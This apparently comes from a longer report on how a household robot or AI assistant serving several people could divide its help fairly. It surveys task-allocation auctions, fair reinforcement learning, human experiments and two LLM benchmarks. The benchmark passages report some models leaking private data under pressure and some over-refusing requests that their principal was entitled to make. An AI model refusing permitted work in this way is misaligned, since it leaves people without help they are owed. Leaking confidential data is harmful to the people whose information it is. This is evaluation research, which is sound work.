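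Household requests usually arrive one at a time. Gerkey and Matarić discuss a system called MURDOCH, which gives each new task to the fittest available robot. This achieves at least a third of the total utility that would be possible if all the tasks were known in advance, and no method can guarantee more if it has no model of future tasks and cannot reassign robots. The same guarantee would hold in Rosa and Tom's house, but it covers only total utility, so Tom may keep getting the best robot if he makes most of his requests first thing in the morning.

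Assignment also assumes that a robot's fitness for a task does not depend on what the other robots are doing. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends Gerkey and Matarić's classification to cases where it does, which it calls "interrelated utilities". For example, a road is less useful to a delivery robot when other robots are blocking it. This is more like Tom's music keeping Rosa awake than like Rosa worrying about him, because no robot's utility in such a model depends on how well another robot fares.

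### Auctions

An auction assigns tasks to robots well without collecting all the information in one place. Kalra and colleagues illustrate this with robots that collect data on Mars. The team offers up to $50 in virtual money for visiting a site, and each metre of travel costs a robot $2. A robot 5 metres away bids $10, one 10 metres away bids $20, and the nearer robot wins with the lower bid.

With several tasks, prices can coordinate the robots. If each robot in the earlier table of fitness scores buys the task that gives it the most fitness minus price, both want task 1 when prices are zero. Once the price of task 1 rises above 2, A switches to task 2, because 9 minus the price is less than 7. B still wants task 1 at any price below 7. The market reaches equilibrium when the robots want different tasks, and the result is again the assignment worth 15. Gerkey and Matarić give the general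 result that the assignment at such an equilibrium is optimal.

The robots in these markets are selfish only in a technical sense. In *TraderBots* (Dias and Stentz, 2003), each robot's main goal is to maximise its own profit, but the designers choose the revenues and costs so that profit-seeking moves the team towards the best overall plan. In the Mars example, if the winner is paid its own bid, a truly selfish robot that knew about the $20 bid would ask for $19 instead of $10. A Vickrey auction removes this incentive by basing the price on the second-best bid. Kalra and colleagues point out that the two types of auction allocate tasks the same way if the robots are designed to be truthful, so a robot team can often do without this protection.

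The designer cannot make Rosa truthful in this way, so a household auction would need the protection, as well as a currency that people value. Real money favours whoever is richer, and some of it has to leave the house, as described earlier for VCG payments. The robot could instead give Rosa and Tom equal numbers of tokens to spend on its time. This would fail in a single auction, because leftover tokens would be worthless and both would bid everything they had. Over many weeks, they would have a reason to save tokens for the hours that matter most to them. The bids would then show how much Rosa values one hour compared with another, but not how her well-being compares with Tom's. Giving them equal allowances would be a decision about how much each person counts, which the designer would have to defend.

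An auction also needs a goal before it begins. Kalra and colleagues' definition of the method includes a global objective that represents the system designer's preferences. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005), an earlier and shorter survey, says that one of the method's biggest drawbacks is the lack of a formal way to design suitable costs and revenues. For a robot with two users, those costs and revenues would have to reflect how much each person's well-being counts, a question Cloos left open.

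### Planning for one shared score

Assignments and auctions divide up tasks that somebody has already listed. A more general model covers everything a team does over time, including what each robot can observe. This is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP:

$$(n, S, A_1, \ldots, A_n, T, R, \Omega_1, \ldots, \Omega_n, O)$$

As in a stochastic game, $n$ members act at each step and $T$ gives the probability of the next state. Each member $i$ receives its own observation from the set $\Omega_i$, with probabilities given by $O$, and must act on what it has observed so far. All members share a single reward function, $R$, so their interests cannot conflict.

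Such problems are extremely hard to solve exactly, because a plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations a robot might receive. Suppose two robots each have three actions and receive one of two possible observations after each step. For three steps, each robot's plan covers 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, which allows 3⁷ = 2,187 plans per robot and about 4.8 million pairs of plans. For five steps, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete even for two robots, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Researchers therefore rely on approximations or special structure in the problem.

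The model fits a house with two robots well. For example, the upstairs robot might see Tom get out of bed just as the downstairs robot is about to mop. If the designer has decided how to weigh Rosa and Tom, the weighted sum of their rewards can serve as the common reward. The robots can then plan what each should do when they are out of contact. If they share every observation instantly over the house's wireless network, they can act as one decision-maker, and the problem becomes an ordinary partially observable MDP, which is still difficult but usually much easier to solve than the original one.

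Rosa and Tom should not be treated as members of the team, because they do not share one reward. A very devoted couple might share one if each cared as much about the other's private well-being as about their own, because both would then want to maximise the same total. In the earlier examples, Rosa and Tom care about each other much less than that.

### Splitting the team's value

A shared score makes it difficult for a robot to learn which of its own actions helped. If the kitchen is clean, the washing robot cannot tell from the score how much it contributed. Value decomposition methods split the long-run value of the team's joint action into a part for each member. Leaving out the observations, the simplest version is

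$$Q_{\text{total}}(a_1, \ldots, a_n) = Q_1(a_1) + \cdots + Q_n(a_n)$$

During training, a computer adjusts the parts until their sum predicts the team's score. Afterwards, each robot chooses the action with the highest value in its own part. Because the parts are added, these separate choices give the highest total. A later method, QMIX, allows other ways of combining the parts, as long as raising one part never lowers the total.

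Neither version can represent every team. Suppose cleaning a small kitchen is worth 8 if one robot does it, 6 if both do it and get in each other's way, and 0 if neither does. The first robot should then clean if the second stays out, but not if the second is already cleaning, so no fixed ranking of the first robot's actions is right in both cases.

Even when the split works, the parts do not measure who benefits. If one robot's washing adds 6 to the team's score and another's drying adds 4, the first robot's part could be 6 for washing and 0 for doing nothing, and the second's could be 4 for drying and 0 for doing nothing. But the parts could also be 106 and 100 for the first robot and −96 and −100 for the second, which would give the same totals and the same behaviour. If the parts represented Rosa's and Tom's well-being, this second split would describe Rosa as very happy and Tom as very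 unhappy.

Value decomposition works out the parts of a given total, so it cannot replace the social welfare function that a robot serving two people needs to combine their well-being into a total. Once the designer has chosen a weighted sum, splitting it can make planning easier when helping one person does not limit the help for the other, as with the medication reminders from two bedside speakers.

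### Rewarding a member's contribution

Difference rewards are another way to show a robot how much it helped. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea around 2000. Each member's reward is the team's score with that member minus the score without it:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the team's score, $a$ is what everyone does, and $a_{-i}$ is the same set of actions with member $i$'s removed.

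In the assignment worth 15, A does task 2 and B does task 1. Without A the score would be 8, so A's difference reward is 7. Suppose A now joins B at task 1, and two robots at the same task achieve only what the better one would alone. A's fitness for its task rises from 7 to 9, but the team's score drops from 15 to 9 and A's difference reward drops to 9 − 8 = 1. A robot that maximised its own fitness would make this switch, but one that maximised its difference reward would not. This is because, for any member $i$, $G(a_{-i})$ does not depend on what $i$ does, so any change in $i$'s action changes $i$'s difference reward and the team's score by the same amount.

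The designer can write this reward into a robot's program. With people, something has to change what they receive, and VCG payments do this. For the two hours of help, Rosa would pay nothing and Tom would pay 2, because his presence keeps her from taking the morning hour. Rosa would end up with 7 and Tom with 6, which is what each adds to the best possible total, since Tom alone could get 8 and Rosa alone could get 9. The simple difference reward would give Tom 8, because it keeps Rosa's actions fixed when it calculates the total without him. The formula therefore transfers to people who are willing to make such payments.

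The difference reward would be a terrible way to decide whom to help, because it measures what a member contributes to the total, and a person's claim on a household robot does not depend on being useful. When Tom is in bed with flu, he contributes nothing to the household's chores, so his difference reward for them is zero, but he needs more help than usual.

The idea is more helpful for judging the robot itself. In the half-cleaned kitchen example, the robot's contribution is 0.5 if the calculation keeps people's behaviour fixed, as difference rewards usually do for teammates, but −2 if it accounts for the housemates leaving the job unfinished. A designer who borrows the formula therefore has to add a prediction of how people will respond.

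### Self-interested agents and fair policies

A defender of Cloos could reply that obedient teams are only one part of research on multiple agents. In stochastic games, each agent has its own reward. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites work on non-cooperative games, and *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026) uses game theory to assign tasks. Other researchers have looked for policies that are fair to every agent instead of maximising the total reward.

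One of the first attempts, according to *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), was by Zhang and Shah in 2014. Their aim, regularised max–min fairness, is to make the worst-off agent do as well as possible while giving some weight to overall performance. In simplified form, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\min_i V_i(\pi) + \varepsilon \sum_i V_i(\pi)$$

where $V_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s long-run value and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Zhang and Shah solve this by linear programming or as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses the policy and the other chooses which agents to count, always favouring the worst-off. The Nash equilibrium gives the fair policy. Game theory here is a method of computation, and the players are not the people whom the policy affects.

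This objective would help with Rosa's complaint that she always has to give way. If she gets the morning hour one day in nine and Tom gets it on the other eight, each averages 65/9, or about 7.2. No other division of the mornings gives the worse-off person more. The average daily total falls only from 15 to 14.4.

But Rosa can still gain by lying. If she again reports the evening as worth 1, the robot estimates that she suffers badly on most days and gives her the morning on 7 days out of 15. Her true average rises to about 7.9 and Tom's falls to 4.7, but the robot calculates that both average 4.7. People have a reason to appear worse off than they are because a fair objective protects whoever appears to be worst off.

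Later work offers more ways to define fairness. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes axioms for choosing a measure of fairness and tests three candidates against them: the Nash product, the minimum, and a generalised Gini function, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. This could help a designer justify a social welfare function. However, if every agent chooses its own actions, the time needed to compute the best joint policy grows exponentially with the number of agents, which matters less for two housemates than for a large team.

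Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, start from evidence that simply maximising a team's reward can produce unfair outcomes for its members. To make outcomes fairer, they use equivariant policies, which roughly means that if two members swapped situations, their actions would swap too. A softer version, which only discourages departures from this rule, achieved a higher team reward than the strict one and was still fairer than having no rule. They also found that how much reward a team loses by being fair depends on how skilled the agents are.

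A household robot could follow the same principle by treating Rosa as it would treat Tom in her position. This would rule out favouring someone by name, but it would still allow the robot to neglect whoever is harder to help, as long as it would neglect the other person in the same circumstances.

A formula that looks fair can have a different purpose. Gerkey and Matarić describe a problem in which a team minimises the longest time that any robot spends on its tasks. This spreads the work out, but the purpose is to finish the mission sooner. If people did the work, a designer who wanted to be fair would also have to consider how tiring or unpleasant each task was.

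The defender's reply is therefore right about fairness. Multi-agent research offers precise definitions of fair policies and algorithms for finding them, and a household robot could use both. The reply is half right about private interests, because these methods give each person a separate reward but generally treat those rewards as known. The designer would still need a common scale for well-being, an arrangement that Rosa and Tom are willing to accept, and a way to get honest reports, which would have to come from the methods for honest feedback described earlier.

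Learning a fair policy by trial and error would also be a problem in a real house. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) guarantees a nearly optimal policy for several kinds of fairness, including max–min, after enough samples. The bound on the number of samples has the fourth power of the number of states as a factor. For the small office with 400 states, this factor alone is more than 25 billion. The bound is for the worst case, and a simulator could provide most of the samples, but it would need a good model of how Rosa and Tom behave. Without one, the robot would have to try out unfair policies on them to learn which policies are fair.

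## Experiments with robots and assistants that serve several people

Researchers have tested how people respond to unequal policies, but only in short games and building tasks. The results give some idea of how Rosa and Tom might react if a robot regularly gave one of them more than the other.

### Sharing out building blocks

In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) asked 62 pairs of people to build the tallest tower they could from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm handed out the blocks one at a time, and only the person who received a block could place it. In 32 pairs each person got ten blocks, and in the other 30 one person got 13 and the other seven. The researchers told everyone that the robot had learned from hundreds of earlier teams and would give each block to whoever could help most at that moment. In reality, an experimenter controlled the arm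 from another room and followed a fixed sequence.

Afterwards the participants rated their relationship with their partner, including whether the activity had made them trust each other. Pairs with equal shares gave an average rating of 6.16 out of 7 and pairs with unequal shares 5.65, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The heights of the towers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

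The robot's choices may not be the only cause, because people's bonuses also depended on their share of the blocks. The researchers told every pair that it had earned a bonus of $8. They paid partners with equal shares $4 each and partners with unequal shares $6 and $2, a wider gap than if they had divided the money in proportion to the blocks (a split of 13 to 7 gives $5.20 and $2.80). People answered the questions after receiving the money. The analysis also averages the two partners' ratings, so it does not show whether the person with seven blocks was less happy than the person with 13.

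Still, a video of one pair suggests that the blocks mattered too. A woman holds out her hand for the next block, but the arm gives it to her partner, and she pulls her hand back, looking tense. He also looks uncomfortable, and then they smile awkwardly at each other.

### A guaranteed share of the turns

A household robot has to decide for itself who gets its help. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, designed an algorithm for a robot that wants its team to do well but does not know at first who is good at the task. A standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.) Here each teammate takes the place of a machine. A common solution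 gives the next turn to the person $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the person's average score so far, $n_i$ is the number of turns they have had and $T$ is the total number of turns in the task. The second term favours people who have had few turns, since the robot knows less about them.

In the long run this rule gives nearly every turn to the best player. Claure and colleagues therefore reserve some turns for each person. With a guaranteed share of 25%, each of two players gets one turn in every four and the algorithm assigns the other two. With 33% the algorithm assigns one turn in three, and with 50% the players alternate. The researchers prove that on the unreserved turns, the algorithm's loss compared with always choosing the better player grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns.

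They tested the three shares on 282 people, who played in pairs. The game was an online version of Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks together. Each pair had 30 turns of seven blocks and tried to get the highest joint score. The weaker player of each pair trusted the system significantly more with a guaranteed share of 33% than with 25%. Trust was also higher with 50% than with 25%, but not significantly. This evidence is thin. The paper reports a p-value of 0.025 for the overall effect on trust, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.045, just inside the usual limit of 0.05.

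Ratings of fairness did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Within the 25% condition, weaker players rated their own share as less fair than stronger players did (3.97 against 4.82 out of 7). Some accepted the reason for their smaller share, and one wrote that the other player was much better and "thus they deserved to play more pieces than myself".

Favouring the stronger player also did not raise the team's score. Claure and colleagues suggest that weaker players may have tried less hard when they had fewer turns, and those players' average score per turn was lower in the 25% condition. But the algorithm may not have favoured anyone much. Scores run from 0 to about 1, and after 15 turns each the second term of the formula is still 0.95. If one player's average score is 0.2 higher, the formula settles at roughly 18 turns to 12. The researchers left out a condition with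 no guaranteed share because in pilot games it divided the turns much as the 25% condition did. The experiment therefore mostly compares mild inequality with equality.

A minimum share is easy to explain to Rosa and Tom, and neither can lose it by being hard to help. But it guarantees robot time, not well-being. If Tom is ill, a quarter of the robot's time may be far too little, while Rosa may have no use for her quarter.

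### Being favoured

Larger inequalities have clearer effects. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 232 people played Tetris online with a partner. Participants received fewer turns than their partner, the same number or more, and either a human or an AI system appeared to assign the turns. In the unequal games, one player received 90% of the turns, according to Cosmos' *Unfair! When AI-controlled Tetris turns sour*. People who received fewer turns felt more distant from both their partner and whoever assigned the turns, considered the division less fair and performed worse.

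Whether an AI or a human allocated the turns affected how players saw each other, but not what they thought of the allocator. Players who received more turns saw their partner as less dominant when an AI had made the decision than when a human had. The paper's abstract and Cosmos both report this result, though one sentence in the paper's introduction states the reverse. Perhaps people take a machine's decision as an impartial verdict on who is better. A later summary of this research, *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), mentions that favoured team members felt empowered over their teammates.

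People look for such verdicts even where there are none. One of the tower builders believed that the robot had given them more blocks because it had noticed their gentle touch. If Rosa's robot spends most of the evening with Tom, it should probably tell her why, so that she doesn't assume a worse reason.

People do not necessarily see unequal treatment as fair when it favours them. In Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, 40 people played Space Invaders against a robot, while a second robot, Nao, shot enemies for either side. Each person played three two-minute games. In one game Nao divided its help equally. In each of the other two it helped only one side for a minute, either at the start or at the end. In those two games, Nao always favoured the human player for half the participants and the rival robot for the other half.

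Players rated Nao's fairness over each game as a whole at 3.48 out of 5 when it had helped equally and about 1.6 when it had not. The lower figure averages equal numbers of favoured and unfavoured players. Since the lowest possible rating was 1, the favoured players cannot have averaged more than about 2.3. They too must have thought the help unfair, although they felt closer to Nao than the unfavoured players did and could earn a dollar for each win.

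The ratings also changed during the games. When the unequal minute came first, the fairness rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92, then rose to only 2.22 after a minute of equal help, which was not a significant recovery. Whether the unequal minute came early or late made no difference to the final judgement. A robot that neglects Rosa on Monday may therefore need to do more than treat her equally on Tuesday to make up for it. However, everyone played the equal game first, so some of the drop in later games could come from the order. Since the rival was a robot, the experiment could not show how favouritism affects relations between people.

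### What inequality costs

These experiments provide fairly good evidence that people notice unequal help and think less of a robot that gives it. There is less evidence, from the tower builders and the online Tetris players, that unequal help harms people's relations with each other. Most of the pairs had only a game or a tower in common, so it is hard to say how much of this would apply to Rosa and Tom. Friends might forgive more than strangers, or they might mind more because they expect to keep living together.

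None of the participants needed help more than their partner did, whereas a welfare-maximising robot would usually have a reason for treating people unequally. Rosa is unlikely to feel cheated if the robot abandons her tea because Tom has fallen, but the experiments suggest that she would mind if it did so every day for no reason she could see.

If unequal help damages a friendship, the loss is part of both people's private well-being and belongs in the robot's calculation. In the earlier example of three evening plans, the plan worth 11 to Rosa and 1 to Tom has the highest total, 12, and the plan worth 5 to each has a total of 10. Suppose that either unequal plan also makes Rosa and Tom enjoy each other's company less. If that loss is more than 1 each, the equal plan has the highest total. A robot that adds up well-being can therefore have a reason to divide its help equally, without a separate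 rule about fairness. The size of the loss is hard to find, because half a point on a seven-point questionnaire cannot be converted into these units.

### Language models with several users

In the experiments so far, researchers or a simple formula decided how to divide the help. An assistant based on a language model has to work out from conversation what each person wants and whose request to follow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, test this with Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office situations that they released in April 2026 and later revised. In slightly simplified notation, the assistant should choose the action $a$ that achieves

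$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a)$$

This is the usual weighted sum of people's utilities, except that the assistant must choose from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of permitted actions. Two kinds of rule limit this set. The assistant may not put a request ahead of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it may not reveal private information to anyone without permission to see it.

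Each of the three tasks uses a special case of the formula. In the instruction task, the assistant receives several requests at once, such as a chief executive's order to stop developing a product and an engineer's request to continue. It must decide which to accept and then carry those out. In the access task, it guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and must answer an authorised user while refusing others, some of whom lie about their permissions or pressure it. In the meeting task, it asks several people when they are free and must find a time that suits everyone whose attendance is required. All users have equal weight in this task.

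Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. These are the scores of five of them, out of 100:

| Model | Instructions carried out | Privacy | Service to authorised users | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 |

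Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 0.86 with compatible requests to 0.62 with conflicting ones, while GLM-5.3's fell only from 0.94 to 0.91.

Disagreement may not explain the whole drop. For four other models, the researchers repeated the conflicting cases with only a top-ranking user's request, which removed the disagreement. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, as expected if disagreement had been the problem. But it hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these two models, the requests in the conflicting cases were probably just harder to carry out.

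Privacy scores generally fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth. GPT-5.2 disclosed no private information in any round, but it also failed to serve authorised users properly about four times in ten. A household assistant that behaved this way would keep Tom's medical details from Rosa, but it might also withhold them from Tom.

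When Yang and colleagues removed every user except the one trying to get private information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less, but GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaking in 32% of conversations. They think the legitimate users had reinforced the rules for GPT-5.2.

Arranging meetings was the hardest task. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. In the rest, it either found no time or chose one that somebody had not agreed to. Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of several people. When a single organiser answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, the four models compared succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 63% to 94% when the organiser's calendars were complete from the start. This is a practical reason for a household robot to keep a separate record for each person, as Cloos wanted for medical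 profiles.

The exact success rates are less informative than the comparisons. Another language model played the users, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found a sample of the situations plausible, but no people took part in the conversations. Newer models may also do better.

A perfect score on Muses-Bench would not show that an assistant can maximise joint welfare, because the designers fixed the weights in advance. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work. In the instruction task, a higher rank outweighs everything below it. If Rosa outranked Tom in a house run this way, a robot that could not do both would tidy her shelf rather than bring him the painkillers he needs. Yang and colleagues say that the hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation. The meeting task, with its equal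 weights, is closer to what a shared home needs, but the assistant still doesn't have to decide how much one person's inconvenience matters compared with another's.

### Loyalty to one person

An assistant can also deal with several people while serving only one of them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study assistants that represent one person, the principal, in conversation with someone whose interests may differ. In one case from their test, PrincipalBench (June 2026), a woman asks $15,000 for a used car and privately tells her assistant that she would accept $12,000. The assistant fails if it reveals this figure, gives in to pressure or hints that she is in a hurry. It also fails if it puts the secret in a written advertisement or mishandles a third person's confidential information. Some cases test whether the assistant still follows the principal's reasonable requests,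 so that it cannot succeed by refusing everything.

Li and Shi ran 36 such cases on 13 models, each with three different sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of trials, three failed in more than half, and one was in between. The three worst models mostly failed by refusing requests that their own principal was entitled to make, and rarely revealed secrets. Adding a list of loyalty rules to the instructions, or training smaller models to imitate one that had such rules, reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

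Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is a structural limit. That seems too strong, since they tried only a few methods. In Muses-Bench, GLM-5.3 scored above 90 for both privacy and service to authorised users, although that is a different test and involves no bargaining. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells assistants that negotiate bills for customers, so the company has an interest in the kind of loyalty that scores well on Li and Shi's test.

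Loyalty corresponds to giving the principal a weight of 1 and the other person a weight of 0, which can require the opposite of what would serve their joint welfare. Suppose the car's buyer would pay at most $12,500. An assistant that served both people and knew both limits could propose $12,250, and each would gain $250. A loyal assistant that held out for $13,000 would lose the sale.

The same conflict can arise over chores. Suppose the effort and unpleasantness of a week's mopping are a burden of 5 for Rosa but only 1 for Tom, who tells the robot this in confidence. A robot loyal to Tom would keep this secret and bargain for alternate weeks, with an average burden of 3 a week. A robot that maximises their joint welfare would give Tom all the mopping, with a burden of 1 a week, and perhaps give him some other help in return. If it offers him nothing, he will soon learn to say that he hates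 mopping too, which is the problem of misstated wishes again.

Some of the abilities that PrincipalBench tests are also useful in a robot that serves several people. For example, a robot that serves Rosa and Tom should not tell Rosa what Tom has told it about his health, even if she presses it. But a high score for loyalty is no evidence that a robot would treat Rosa and Tom fairly, and it cannot be loyal to each of them against the other.

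### Trying it in a shared home

None of the experiments with people or tests of language models followed people who share a home with a robot, or measured whether dividing its help in a particular way made them healthier or happier months later. In the experiments, real people reacted to unequal help, but the robot was not trying to maximise their well-being. The language models had to weigh up requests from several users, but those users were simulated and had no well-being to measure.

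A study could give similar robots to many households. In some homes the robot would maximise the sum of the residents' private well-being, and in others it would guarantee everyone a minimum share of its time. The researchers would have to measure each person's health and satisfaction separately, since a household average could hide one resident's decline. They would also need to ask people privately about their housemates, and compare what residents tell the robot they want with what they tell the researchers.

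The study would have to be large. The effect on the tower builders' relationships was big enough to detect reliably with about 30 pairs in each group. It is quite possible that the effect would be half that size once the novelty has worn off, and detecting it would then take about 120 households in each group. Fewer households would be needed if each tried both rules in turn, but a quarrel that began under one rule might well continue under the other.
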